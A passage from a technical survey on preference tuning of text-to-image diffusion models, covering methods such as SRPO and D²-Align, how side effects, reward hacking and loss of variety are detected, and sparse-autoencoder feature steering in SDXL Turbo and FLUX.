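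SRPO, short for Semantic Relative Preference Optimization, leaves the pictures alone and changes the prompt that the reward model receives. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) introduced it. The method scores the same picture twice, adding words for a desired property to the prompt the first time and words for its opposite the second time. The reward is the difference:

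$$r_{\text{SRPO}} = r(c^+, x) - r(c^-, x) .$$

For example, $c^+$ might describe a realistic photo and $c^-$ a computer rendering. If extra brightness raises both scores by 0.4, it adds nothing to the reward. If more natural skin raises the first score by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1, it adds 0.4 to the reward. In reward models built on CLIP, the score is proportional to the product of an image vector $g(x)$ and a text vector $t(c)$, so the difference between the two scores is proportional to $g(x)\cdot\bigl(t(c^+) - t(c^-)\bigr)$. The control words therefore determine a direction in the reward model's representation, and training moves the generator's images along it. Training FLUX.1-dev this way more than tripled the shares of images that human evaluators rated excellent for realism and for aesthetic quality.

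HPSv2.1 preferred attractive faces even when the prompt asked for an unattractive one. The subtraction could remove this preference, but only if attractiveness raised both scores equally. If the reward model associates attractive faces with photographs more than with renderings, asking for realism would still reward attractiveness.

### Whether other attributes move too

Even with a perfect reward and perfect training, tuning for one attribute is likely to change others. The ideal tuned model described earlier produces high-scoring pictures more often but keeps the relative frequencies of pictures with equal scores. Suppose the reward measures only photorealism, and half of the base model's pictures are photorealistic. Of these, 80% have a blurred background, compared with 20% of the others, so half of all pictures have one. If tuning raises the share of photorealistic pictures to 90%, the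 share with blurred backgrounds rises to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$, although the reward does not measure blur. Preventing this would require another term that holds blur constant, and someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

Xu and colleagues looked for such side effects most directly. They trained Stable Diffusion XL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic, then used VisionReward's questions to score its pictures for 10,000 prompts. Scores had drifted on several of the 18 groups of questions, and the preference data showed the same kind of bias. To fix this, they kept only pairs in which the winner scored at least as well as the loser on every main dimension, which left 760,000 of roughly 1.76 million possible image pairs. Training on these raised scores on all four image dimensions they reported: composition, quality, fidelity and safety.

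Their more revealing test used a video generator. The scores below come from VisionReward:

| Training | Match to prompt | Amount of motion | Preservation of shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.653 |
| ordinary DPO | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.741 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.721 |

Ordinary DPO kept shapes more stable but reduced motion and weakened the match to the prompt. Filtering the pairs restored the match to the prompt but recovered only about half of the lost motion, even though every winner in the filtered pairs had scored at least as high on motion as its loser. Training on pairs without visible trade-offs can therefore still produce a model that has them. VisionReward was also used to choose the training pairs, so these scores cannot reveal side effects that its questions don't cover.

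Kao and colleagues used their rules to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and reported results by category. These are some of the scores on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts:

| Category | Base model | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on rules from HPSv3's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| style | 87.6 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| relations between objects | 66.8 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
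| layout | 73.1 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| grammar of the prompt | 62.3 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| overall | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |

The rules did better than HPSv3's single score in all these categories, but the model still got worse at short prompts that depend on grammar. Its grammar score on long prompts rose from 63.2 to 66.8, so the drop may be specific to short prompts or partly chance. On another benchmark, TIIF, the score for relations in long prompts fell from 73.5 to 69.8. Even so, thirty annotators chose this method's picture 44.8% of the time when shown it beside three others, including the base model's.

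Besides causing the photorealistic drift in FLUX.2-dev, the Arena recipe badly damaged text rendering in Ideogram-4. Ban and colleagues found these side effects and tried to correct them. For the text, they added another named reward, which transcribes the text in each picture and compares it with the text requested. Reddy and colleagues measured only text accuracy, so they did not test whether Di3PO also changed the colours, faces or layout, even though the method is meant to isolate one attribute.

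Most of these measurements concern quality or fit to the prompt, because benchmarks exist for those. Kao and colleagues' rules do not mention age, gender or race, and neither of their two benchmarks measures how these attributes change when the prompt does not specify them. A generator could therefore score higher in every category and still produce younger faces than before.

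## Detecting changes in the generated pictures

The side effects described so far were found because a benchmark already measured them or someone happened to notice them. A more systematic method is to give the base model and the tuned model the same prompts, starting noise, guidance scale and number of steps, then compare the two pictures in each pair. Only the weights differ, so any difference within a pair comes from the tuning.

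A single pair of pictures is weak evidence of a change. A cat that faced left may now face right while the share of left-facing cats stays the same. The comparison needs many prompts and a control for chance. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of what else changes when developers adapt an image generator, used 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. As a control, it also ran the base model on the same prompts with new noise. Differences between two runs of the same model are due to chance, so the tuned model has to differ from the base model by clearly more than that.

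Sharing the noise also makes the comparison more sensitive. If a property has a standard deviation of 1 in both sets of pictures, its difference within a pair has a variance of $2 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the property's correlation between paired pictures. If $\rho$ is 0.8 with shared noise and 0.5 with new noise, the variances are 0.4 and 1. The new-noise control therefore tends to overstate the role of chance, which makes it conservative. Heavy tuning reduces the advantage of sharing noise, because the same noise then leads to less similar pictures.

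### Programs that put differences into words

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced VisDiff, a program that finds differences between two sets of pictures without a list of suspected differences. A captioning model describes 20 random pictures from each set, and GPT-4 uses the captions to propose phrases that fit the first set better. After several rounds, CLIP scores how well each phrase fits every picture in both sets. VisDiff ranks the phrases by the probability that a random picture from the first set fits the phrase better than a random picture from the second, and drops phrases that fail a significance test.

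On the 50 hardest test cases, such as telling people practising yoga from people meditating in the same mountains, VisDiff's top phrase scored 61%, with half credit for partial matches, and the best of its top five phrases scored 80%. Dunlap and colleagues also tested mixed sets, which are closer to what tuning produces, since it usually makes an attribute more common but not universal. When about 70% of one set and 30% of the other had the attribute, the top phrase still scored 49%. When both sets had the same mixture, the score was near zero, as it should be.

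When comparing Stable Diffusion 1 with Stable Diffusion 2, VisDiff reported that the newer model's pictures had more vibrant, contrasting colours and more often had frames or borders, which nobody had noticed before. Measurements on 10,000 prompts not used to propose the colour difference confirmed it, but it was small, with a saturation of 98.0 for the newer model against 93.5 for the older one. Because a correct description can refer to a slight change, the size of the change should be measured directly where possible.

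VisDiff pools all prompts, so it can miss a change that only a few of them bring out. CompCon, which Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, introduced, also looks for the prompts responsible. A vision-language model first sees one model's pictures above the other's for the same prompt and names attributes that are more common in the top row. For each attribute $a$, CompCon then marks a prompt as diverging if

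$$s(a, x_1) > t \quad\text{and}\quad s(a, x_1) - s(a, x_2) > \delta ,$$

where $s$ is CLIP's similarity between the attribute and a picture. In the benchmark tests $t$ was 0.2 and $\delta$ was 0.05, so similarities of 0.27 and 0.20 count as diverging, but 0.27 and 0.24 do not.

Next, a language model reads 25 diverging prompts and 25 others, describes what only the diverging ones have in common, and writes 25 new prompts that fit the description. Both generators generate pictures from the new prompts, and the description's score is the share of these prompts that diverge. The new prompts are then added to the old ones for another round.

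To test this, Dunlap and colleagues built 60 artificial differences by adding an attribute, such as neon colours, to one copy of each prompt and giving both copies to the same generator. CompCon's top attribute scored 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff. Its description of the responsible prompts scored 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five. On real generators, CompCon found that PixArt draws flames for prompts about strong emotions, and wet streets for prompts about sadness or emptiness in a city. Finding attributes cost about 50 cents in calls to GPT-4o, and each further round cost about two cents per attribute.

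These comparisons used separately developed models, so the flames could come from PixArt's training data, its architecture or its text encoder. Running CompCon on a base model and its tuned version would remove that ambiguity. Both programs would still miss anything CLIP cannot detect, probably including a sixth finger.

### Counting concepts in finished pictures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a fixed list of concepts to count. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained one with 32,000 features on embeddings from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions. Their SAE describes finished pictures, so it works with any generator. Ordinary SAEs often learn different directions when trained from a new random seed. To make theirs more stable, Bohacek and colleagues required every direction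 to be a weighted average of embeddings of real images.

If $\bar a_k$ is the average activation of concept $k$ over a set of pictures, the drift score is

$$\omega_k = \sigma\bigl(\bar a_k^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar a_k^{\,\text{base}}\bigr).$$

A score of 0.5 means no change. If the average rises from 0.2 to 1.6, the difference is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. Bohacek and colleagues originally compared generated pictures with real ones and singled out concepts that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, which requires a difference of more than about 2.2 in either direction. Bird feeders and the white space on documents appeared far too rarely in the generated pictures, and palm trees appeared far too often.

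Because the score depends on the absolute change, it can hide the loss of a rare concept. Suppose a concept has an activation of 10 in 1% of the base model's pictures and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.1. If tuning removes the concept, the score is still 0.475, which looks like almost no change. Comparing the share of pictures in which a concept is active would reveal the loss.

Bohacek and colleagues also used their method to compare Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without DPO. For each caption, they measured the distance between the concept activations of the generated picture and those of the real picture that the caption came from. With DPO, the median distance was lower and the distances varied less. They conclude that DPO brings the generated concepts closer to the training data. This seems to conflict with the rising FID that Wang and colleagues observed during Diffusion-DPO.

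Both can be true, because a generator can get closer to each real picture by becoming less varied. Suppose a concept has strength 0 in half of the real pictures and 2 in the other half, and the caption doesn't indicate which. A generator that also draws 0 or 2 at random is wrong by 2 half of the time, so its average squared error is 2. A generator that always draws 1 has an average squared error of only 1, although its pictures no longer vary. The DPO result may therefore mean that the tuned pictures are more typical, but only a separate measure of variety could show whether they are.

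### Damage that averages hide

Laria and colleagues used the drift score to study two other kinds of adaptation. Concept removal trains a generator to stop drawing something, here nudity, and customisation trains it to draw a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. In the control with new noise, the scores clustered around 0.5. In most adapted models they spread much further, with some concepts scoring near 0 or 1.

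To test whether such shifts harm the generator, the researchers used it to generate 240 pictures of each class in a standard image dataset and averaged the CLIP embeddings for each class into a prototype. They then assigned real test photographs to the nearest prototype. If a generator gets worse at generating trucks, its truck prototype shifts, and some photographs of trucks end up closer to the prototypes of other classes.

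One removal method, EraseDiff, badly damaged the model. The FID between the edited model's pictures and the base model's was 322, and accuracy on one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fell by 91.9 points. Another method, SPM, had an FID of 3.6, but accuracy on one class still fell by 18.9 points. FID uses statistics of the whole set, so it dilutes a change that affects only a small share of the pictures. If every picture shifts by 10 units along one feature, the average moves by 10, which adds 100 to the FID because the formula squares the shift. If only 1% of the pictures shift that far, the average moves by 0.1, which adds 0.01.

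The figure of 18.9 points needs some caution because it is the worst result among ten classes, and the new-noise control covered the concept scores but not this test. A class can also lose accuracy because a neighbouring prototype moved closer to its photographs, even if the generator draws the class as well as before. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was customised with a method called DreamBooth, it lost only 2.9 points on flowers on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2. Laria and colleagues interpret the large deviation as a sign of severe damage to a few classes, but it was calculated across models customised to ten different subjects, so it mainly shows that some of those models lost more accuracy than others.

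Their tool, also called DriftScope, searches for the affected words directly. It compares the two models' cross-attention maps, the weights that link image positions to pieces of the prompt. For a prompt $p$, the divergence is

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert A^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}}(p, z_s) - A^{(\ell)}_{\text{adapted}}(p, z_s)\bigr\rVert_1 ,$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the map in layer $\ell$ and $z_1$ to $z_S$ are fixed noise seeds. A small language model fills the blank in a template such as "A photo of a …", and DriftScope adjusts a few trainable vectors in front of the template until the chosen word makes $D$ as large as possible. Both generators stay frozen. To save computation, the search runs only the first four denoising steps. It starts 100 times from each of five templates, and the five words that come up most often form the report. Minimising $D$ instead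 gives a list of stable words.

After SPM had removed nudity, the most affected words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet". After it had removed garbage, they included "truck" and "bus". For another removal method, ESD, one of the words was "seal", and a picture that had shown the animal now showed the outside of a house. Laria and colleagues then checked the lists by generating 100 pictures per word from each model and measuring how similar the paired pictures were:

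| Adaptation | Similarity for high-drift words | Similarity for low-drift words |
|---|---|---|
| SPM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The ranking works well for SPM but not for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where pictures for supposedly stable words changed just as much. "Woman" and "girl" appear on both lists for a version of that model customised to a person. Stable Diffusion 3.5, like many current generators, has no separate cross-attention layers, which may be why the method fails there.

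Laria and colleagues tested only concept removal and customisation, which each target a single concept. Preference tuning uses thousands of varied prompts, so its side effects may be distributed differently. The warning about FID still applies, because the dilution comes from FID's formula rather than the kind of training.

### Reward hacking

Most of the evidence on preference tuning itself concerns attributes that researchers chose in advance. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on different rewards to find out which distortions each reward causes. Their generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. It isn't a diffusion model, so the results may not apply in detail to models that are.

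Training on the HPS reward produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became unrealistic and oversaturated. HPS scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of the 3,000 planned steps. Training on rewards from the object detector Grounding DINO, or from a vision-language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Training on each reward raised scores of the same kind and often lowered others. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the pictures remained oversaturated.

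Distorted structure appeared under every reward, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with a visible fault. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, just over half. ImageReward did best among the existing models, scoring the clean picture higher in 68% of pairs, with ties counted as half. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

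Hong and colleagues then asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and used its probability of answering "no" as an extra reward, called ArtifactReward. A program improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. The resulting reward preferred the clean picture in 80% of the pairs. GPT-4o then rated pictures from the trained generators:

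| Reward | Realism, small model | Aesthetics, small model | Realism, large model | Aesthetics, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS made the large model's pictures less realistic but the small model's more realistic. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps it. ArtifactReward scores also hardly rose when Hong and colleagues trained on any of the other rewards. This is good evidence that those rewards fail to remove structural faults, but weaker evidence that they create them.

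### Preference mode collapse

A tuned generator can also make attractive pictures that all look alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference mode collapse and introduces a benchmark for it, DivGenBench. Its 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties, explicitly ask for variety, for example "an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows" or a fire hydrant in the Rococo style.

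The benchmark scores identity by the average similarity between the generated faces, as measured by a face-recognition network, so lower is better. It scores style by matching each generated picture to the nearest real painting, estimating how many different paintings would be matched with an unlimited number of pictures, and dividing this by the corresponding figure for a sample of real paintings. Layout variety is one minus the average overlap between object positions in pictures made from the same prompt. The tone score is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

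Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, including DanceGRPO (closely related to Flow-GRPO) and their own remedy, D²-Align. All used HPSv2.1 as the reward, and one row of the table adds CLIP.

| Training | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
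| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost about three quarters of the style variety. Twenty evaluators noticed the loss too. When choosing the model that best delivered the requested variety in tone, they picked the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Most of these prompts specify a style or lighting, so the loss of variety is also a failure to follow instructions.

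D²-Align changes the direction in which the reward pulls. HPSv2.1 scores a picture by comparing its embedding with the prompt's embedding $e$. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture, and they looked for a vector $b$ that corrects the score more generally. Apart from rescaling, the corrected prompt embedding is

$$\tilde e = (e - b) + \omega\,\bigl[(e + b) - (e - b)\bigr] = e + (2\omega - 1)\,b ,$$

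which is $e + 2b$ for the value they chose, $\omega = 1.5$. In the first stage they freeze the generator and train $b$ to raise the corrected score of its pictures. In the second they freeze $b$ and tune the generator on the corrected score. A plausible reason why this works is that $b$ moves the target towards the kind of pictures the generator already makes, so the reward gives it less reason to abandon them all for one look.

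The comparison with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO is not quite fair, because those methods raised the reward further, and stronger optimisation alone could reduce variety. The fairest comparison in the table is between D²-Align and Flow-GRPO with CLIP, since both reach an HPSv2.1 score of 0.343. D²-Align keeps more variety in all four properties, so the direction of the reward seems to matter as well as its strength. The learned vector worked better than hand-picked words such as "realistic", but developers can't see from the vector what it corrects, as they can from the control words in SRPO.

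### Asking for ugly pictures

Another test is to ask for a picture that most people would dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add to each two to four properties that VisionReward's guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption, and a vision-language model judged which picture fitted the altered caption better.

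DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, failed about 64% of the time, meaning that the picture made for the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than the ordinary picture did. Both DanceFlux and Playground 2.5, an aesthetically tuned relative of Stable Diffusion XL, succeeded significantly less often than their base models. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore did not succeed significantly less often than its base model ($p = 0.57$), although its pictures for the altered prompts looked more conventionally attractive. Fitting the altered prompt even slightly better than the ordinary picture counted as success, so a model could succeed with pictures that were much less ugly than requested.

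A simpler experiment varied only the emotion. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion, and BLIP scored how clearly the face in each picture showed it:

| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

DanceFlux became better at happy faces and much worse at the other three. Flux Krea is also preference-tuned, but on its developers' own taste rather than a general standard, and it drew anger and sadness better than FLUX.1-dev did. It also did best of the FLUX models on the ugly prompts. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to make a generator follow prompts less closely. However, Flux Krea started from an earlier, less tuned version of the model, so the result may be due to its starting point as well as its training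 data.

The reward models are a likely cause. Guo and colleagues took pictures of happy people and edited only the expression. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher in 19% of cases, while BLIP, which has no preference training, did so in 96%. They also collected 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or badly exposed photographs from a photography site. For each, they generated a clean picture of the same content, leaving the style out of the prompt. When HPSv3 scored both against a prompt that asked for the style, it gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

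### The argument over a universal aesthetic

Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should not tune generators towards one general standard of beauty. They accept that average preferences exist and that a system may follow them by default, but they object when these preferences override an explicit request. They think a generator is a creative tool, like Photoshop, and should carry out the user's intention. If it returns a beautified picture instead, users may gradually adapt their taste to what the model offers, which they call reversed alignment.

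They add that the average comes from a selected group. Almost 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40 years old. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. These filters remove careless answers, but also much of the evidence that people disagree about what looks good.

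Guo and colleagues respond to the objection that blur and bad lighting are technical faults and that a product should please most of its users. They say that only lack of clarity is arguably a fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. They also point to Google's Nano Banana, which made attractive pictures for plain prompts and followed prompts for ugly pictures far more closely than the open models did. If one model can do both, a product can please most users without ignoring the rest.

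A stronger reply is that most raters prefer the tuned pictures, as the Elo gain of FLUX.2-dev on the Arena leaderboard suggests. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers partial support. In its human evaluation, tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO improved aesthetics but lowered image quality. The researchers then replaced PickScore with a DINOv2-based network trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from reference pictures made by a stronger model, Qwen-Image. People preferred the result to the base model for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. However, that reward used no human votes, so the result does not show that preference data improved the model.

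Majority votes are also a poor measure of how a model handles unusual requests. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for something unattractive. A tuned model that loses all of these comparisons but wins 60% of the others still wins 58.8% overall. Tuning can therefore please most people on most prompts and also make the generator fail to follow some requests, so the two sides can both be right about the facts. They still disagree about how much those requests should count, but developers can at least report results for them separately.

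### What the pictures leave open

These comparisons don't show how the change happened inside the network. When DanceFlux draws a calm face for a prompt about anger, it may have stopped responding to the word "angry", or it may still form an angry face in the early steps and smooth it out later. Both could produce the same finished picture, but they would need different fixes.

DriftScope's attention maps come from inside the network, but they don't establish where a change begins. Once an early layer has changed the developing image, the maps in later layers and steps also differ, even if tuning left those layers untouched. To find the starting point, researchers have to compare the activations themselves, as they already do for language models with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once.

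## Reading and steering features inside an image generator

Before comparing the activations of two models, researchers usually break them into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and test what each feature does. Bohacek and colleagues used an SAE to count concepts in finished pictures. An SAE trained on a generator's own activations also lets a person change a feature while the picture is forming.

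Most of this work studies one generator at a time rather than comparing a base model with its tuned version. It is still relevant to tuning, because researchers must show that a feature for warm light exists and has the effect its label describes before they can claim that tuning strengthened it.

### Training an autoencoder on a generator

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has eleven blocks with cross-attention, where the prompt enters. Surkov and colleagues switched these off one at a time and chose the four that affected the picture most: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

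The SAEs learn from the update each block adds to its input, so their features describe what the block itself contributes. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the update is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers each, so each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Each block has one SAE for all its positions. Running 1.5 million captions through the model, with a single denoising step each, gave 384 million training examples per block.

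The main dictionaries have 5,120 features, and the encoder keeps only the strongest few at each position. With 10 features per position, the SAEs explained 59% to 74% of the variance in the updates, depending on the block, and with 20 they explained 67% to 79%. Replacing a block's update with the SAE's reconstruction slightly changed the generated image. To keep this error out of their experiments, Surkov and colleagues steer by adding a feature's direction to the original update, which preserves the part the SAE doesn't capture.

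The features do not come with names, so GPT-4o wrote short labels for features in down.2.1, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Each label was based on five pictures in which the feature was inactive, nine in which it was increasingly active and the five in which it was strongest, along with copies that hid the inactive regions. This method did not work well for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects.

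Surkov and colleagues checked each label by generating pictures from the 100 captions closest to it in meaning. On average, the labeled feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% in a random baseline. The labels are informative but far from exact, though some of the misses may occur because the generated pictures do not always depict what the caption describes.

### One feature, from patches to an edited picture

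Feature 4977 of up.0.1 activates strongly on pictures generated from prompts about a white tiger in the snow, a bottle next to a tiger and a mural of a tiger. The settings differ, so the feature might respond to tigers as animals or only to their striped fur. Steering can help distinguish the two. If the feature represents the fur, adding it to another subject should change the surface but leave the subject recognisable.

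Write $u_{ij}$ for the block's update in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $f$ for the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The steered update is

$$u'_{ij} = u_{ij} + \alpha\, M_{ij}\, f .$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 at positions the user selected and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the feature. Surkov and colleagues painted one mask over a pirate's face and another over a cat, leaving out its ears, and added feature 4977 in both masked areas. This gave the pirate and the cat a tiger texture, so the researchers labelled 4977 a texture feature.

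Surkov and colleagues made these edits in the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL model, which uses classifier-free guidance and so runs the network with and without the prompt. Suppose adding the feature shifts the noise estimate by $d$ in either run. Adding it to both runs shifts the guided estimate by $d + s(d-d) = d$, where $s$ is the guidance scale. Adding it only to the run with the prompt gives $sd$, and also subtracting it from the run without the prompt gives $(2s-1)d$. At a scale of 5, the three shifts are $d$, $5d$ and $9d$. This simple calculation matches their results. The texture did not appear when they added the feature to both runs, even at twice the strength, and it worked best when they added it to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

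The effect of steering also depends on timing. Steering from the first step to the last changed the picture a lot, while starting later kept more of the original. Features of up.0.1 take effect at later steps than those of down.2.1.

### What the four blocks do

Surkov and colleagues inspected the features of each block and measured how local their effects were. They subtracted ten times a feature's activation and compared how much the pixels changed inside and outside the region where the feature was active. The last column of the table gives the ratio of inside to outside change, calculated from the averages they report.

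| Block | Apparent role | Change inside relative to outside |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition, including which objects appear and how the picture is framed | 1.3 |
| mid.0 | unclear, perhaps positions and relations between objects | 2.1 |
| up.0.0 | local details, such as collars and buttons | 2.7 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | 4.7 |

A user can change the texture of one region with little effect on the rest of the image, but a composition feature changes almost all of the image no matter where it is active.

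A larger test, RIEBench, moves features from one picture to another. The generator runs twice from the same noise, once with the prompt "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and once with "pig" in place of "bunny". A segmentation network marks the two animals, and a program adds the pig's most distinctive features to the bunny run and subtracts some of the bunny's own. Across nine kinds of edit, Surkov and colleagues measured how well the result matched the new prompt for a given amount of change to the picture. SAE features did better than single neurons or the whole activation difference for every kind of edit except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere.

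The program selected features mostly from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and mostly from up.0.0 for the other edits. Although the composition features of down.2.1 had strong effects in manual tests, the program rarely selected them, possibly because the two runs shared their noise and most of their prompt and so already had similar compositions.

Although the SAEs were trained only on one-step generation from SDXL Turbo, they also explained much of the variance in its four-step process and in the 20-step process of the SDXL base model, and their features could steer both. SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, trained further to produce similar pictures in fewer steps. That training evidently left many feature directions usable in both models. It may still have removed others, which an SAE trained on SDXL Turbo could not learn.

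### Steering FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that can also generate an image in one step. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead (almost never active), though the SAE still explained over 60% of the variance. Most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so a small number of features can reconstruct it. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

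The resulting features were easier to describe than single neurons, as judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but steering with a feature generally had an effect only if the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove small details at most. Steering at all seven denoising steps caused visible artefacts, so Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five in their examples.

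They suggest that a feature halfway through the network can only develop something the earlier layers have already prepared. Alternatively, their single-layer intervention may have been too weak. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, but added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. This gave good results in their examples, including some from the 25-step model FLUX.1-dev. However, the examples did not compare related and unrelated prompts, so they do not show which explanation is right. Until someone makes that comparison, a failed edit is weak evidence that a feature's label is wrong.

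### How features change over the denoising steps

The same network runs at every denoising step, but its activations change as the noise disappears. With a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each step, researchers cannot track a feature across steps, because the features of one SAE may not match those of the next. A single SAE for all steps has to detect the same feature in very different activations.

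TIDE, a method for diffusion transformers, trains one SAE and tells it the current step. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, use the same idea in a related kind of network. They adjust the activation $x$ before it enters the encoder:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \bigl(1 + \text{scale}(t)\bigr) + \text{shift}(t) .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in $x$ has its own multiplier. Training determines how the multipliers and shifts depend on the step $t$. Without this adjustment, the networks for the prompt's activations had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

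Knowing the step helps an SAE to recognise a feature, but not to tell when it first mattered, because a feature often stays active long after it appears. The residualised temporal SAE of Yeung and colleagues deals with this by removing whatever one step inherits from the last. They sample the activation $a_i$ at six points during generation, fit a linear prediction of each from the one before, and keep only the part it misses:

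$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i) .$$

If something enters the picture at the fourth point and stays, its raw strengths might be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. When each prediction copies the previous value, the residuals are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with the 1 marking when it entered. One SAE learns from the first activation and the five residuals together, so each feature still covers the whole process.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the residualised SAE's features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between sampled points, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. To test whether this timing is accurate, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. The five features that changed most indicated the right point 60% of the time, compared with 25% for the raw-activation SAE, which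 is no better than guessing. However, the residualised SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, at 47% compared with 58%.

They also compared their method with a TIDE-style SAE on a diffusion transformer, this time switching the class label at one of three points. A classifier that could use only five features identified the switch point 62% of the time with the residualised SAE and 54% with the TIDE-style one. Much of this difference came from how strongly the features changed, because the two SAEs performed equally well once the classifier could not use the size of the change. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each generator and trained each kind of SAE once, so the results may differ for other layers or training runs.

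Tracking when features appear during generation could explain why DanceFlux drew calm faces for prompts about anger, by showing whether features for an angry face appear early and then fade or never appear at all.

### Tracing what drives a feature

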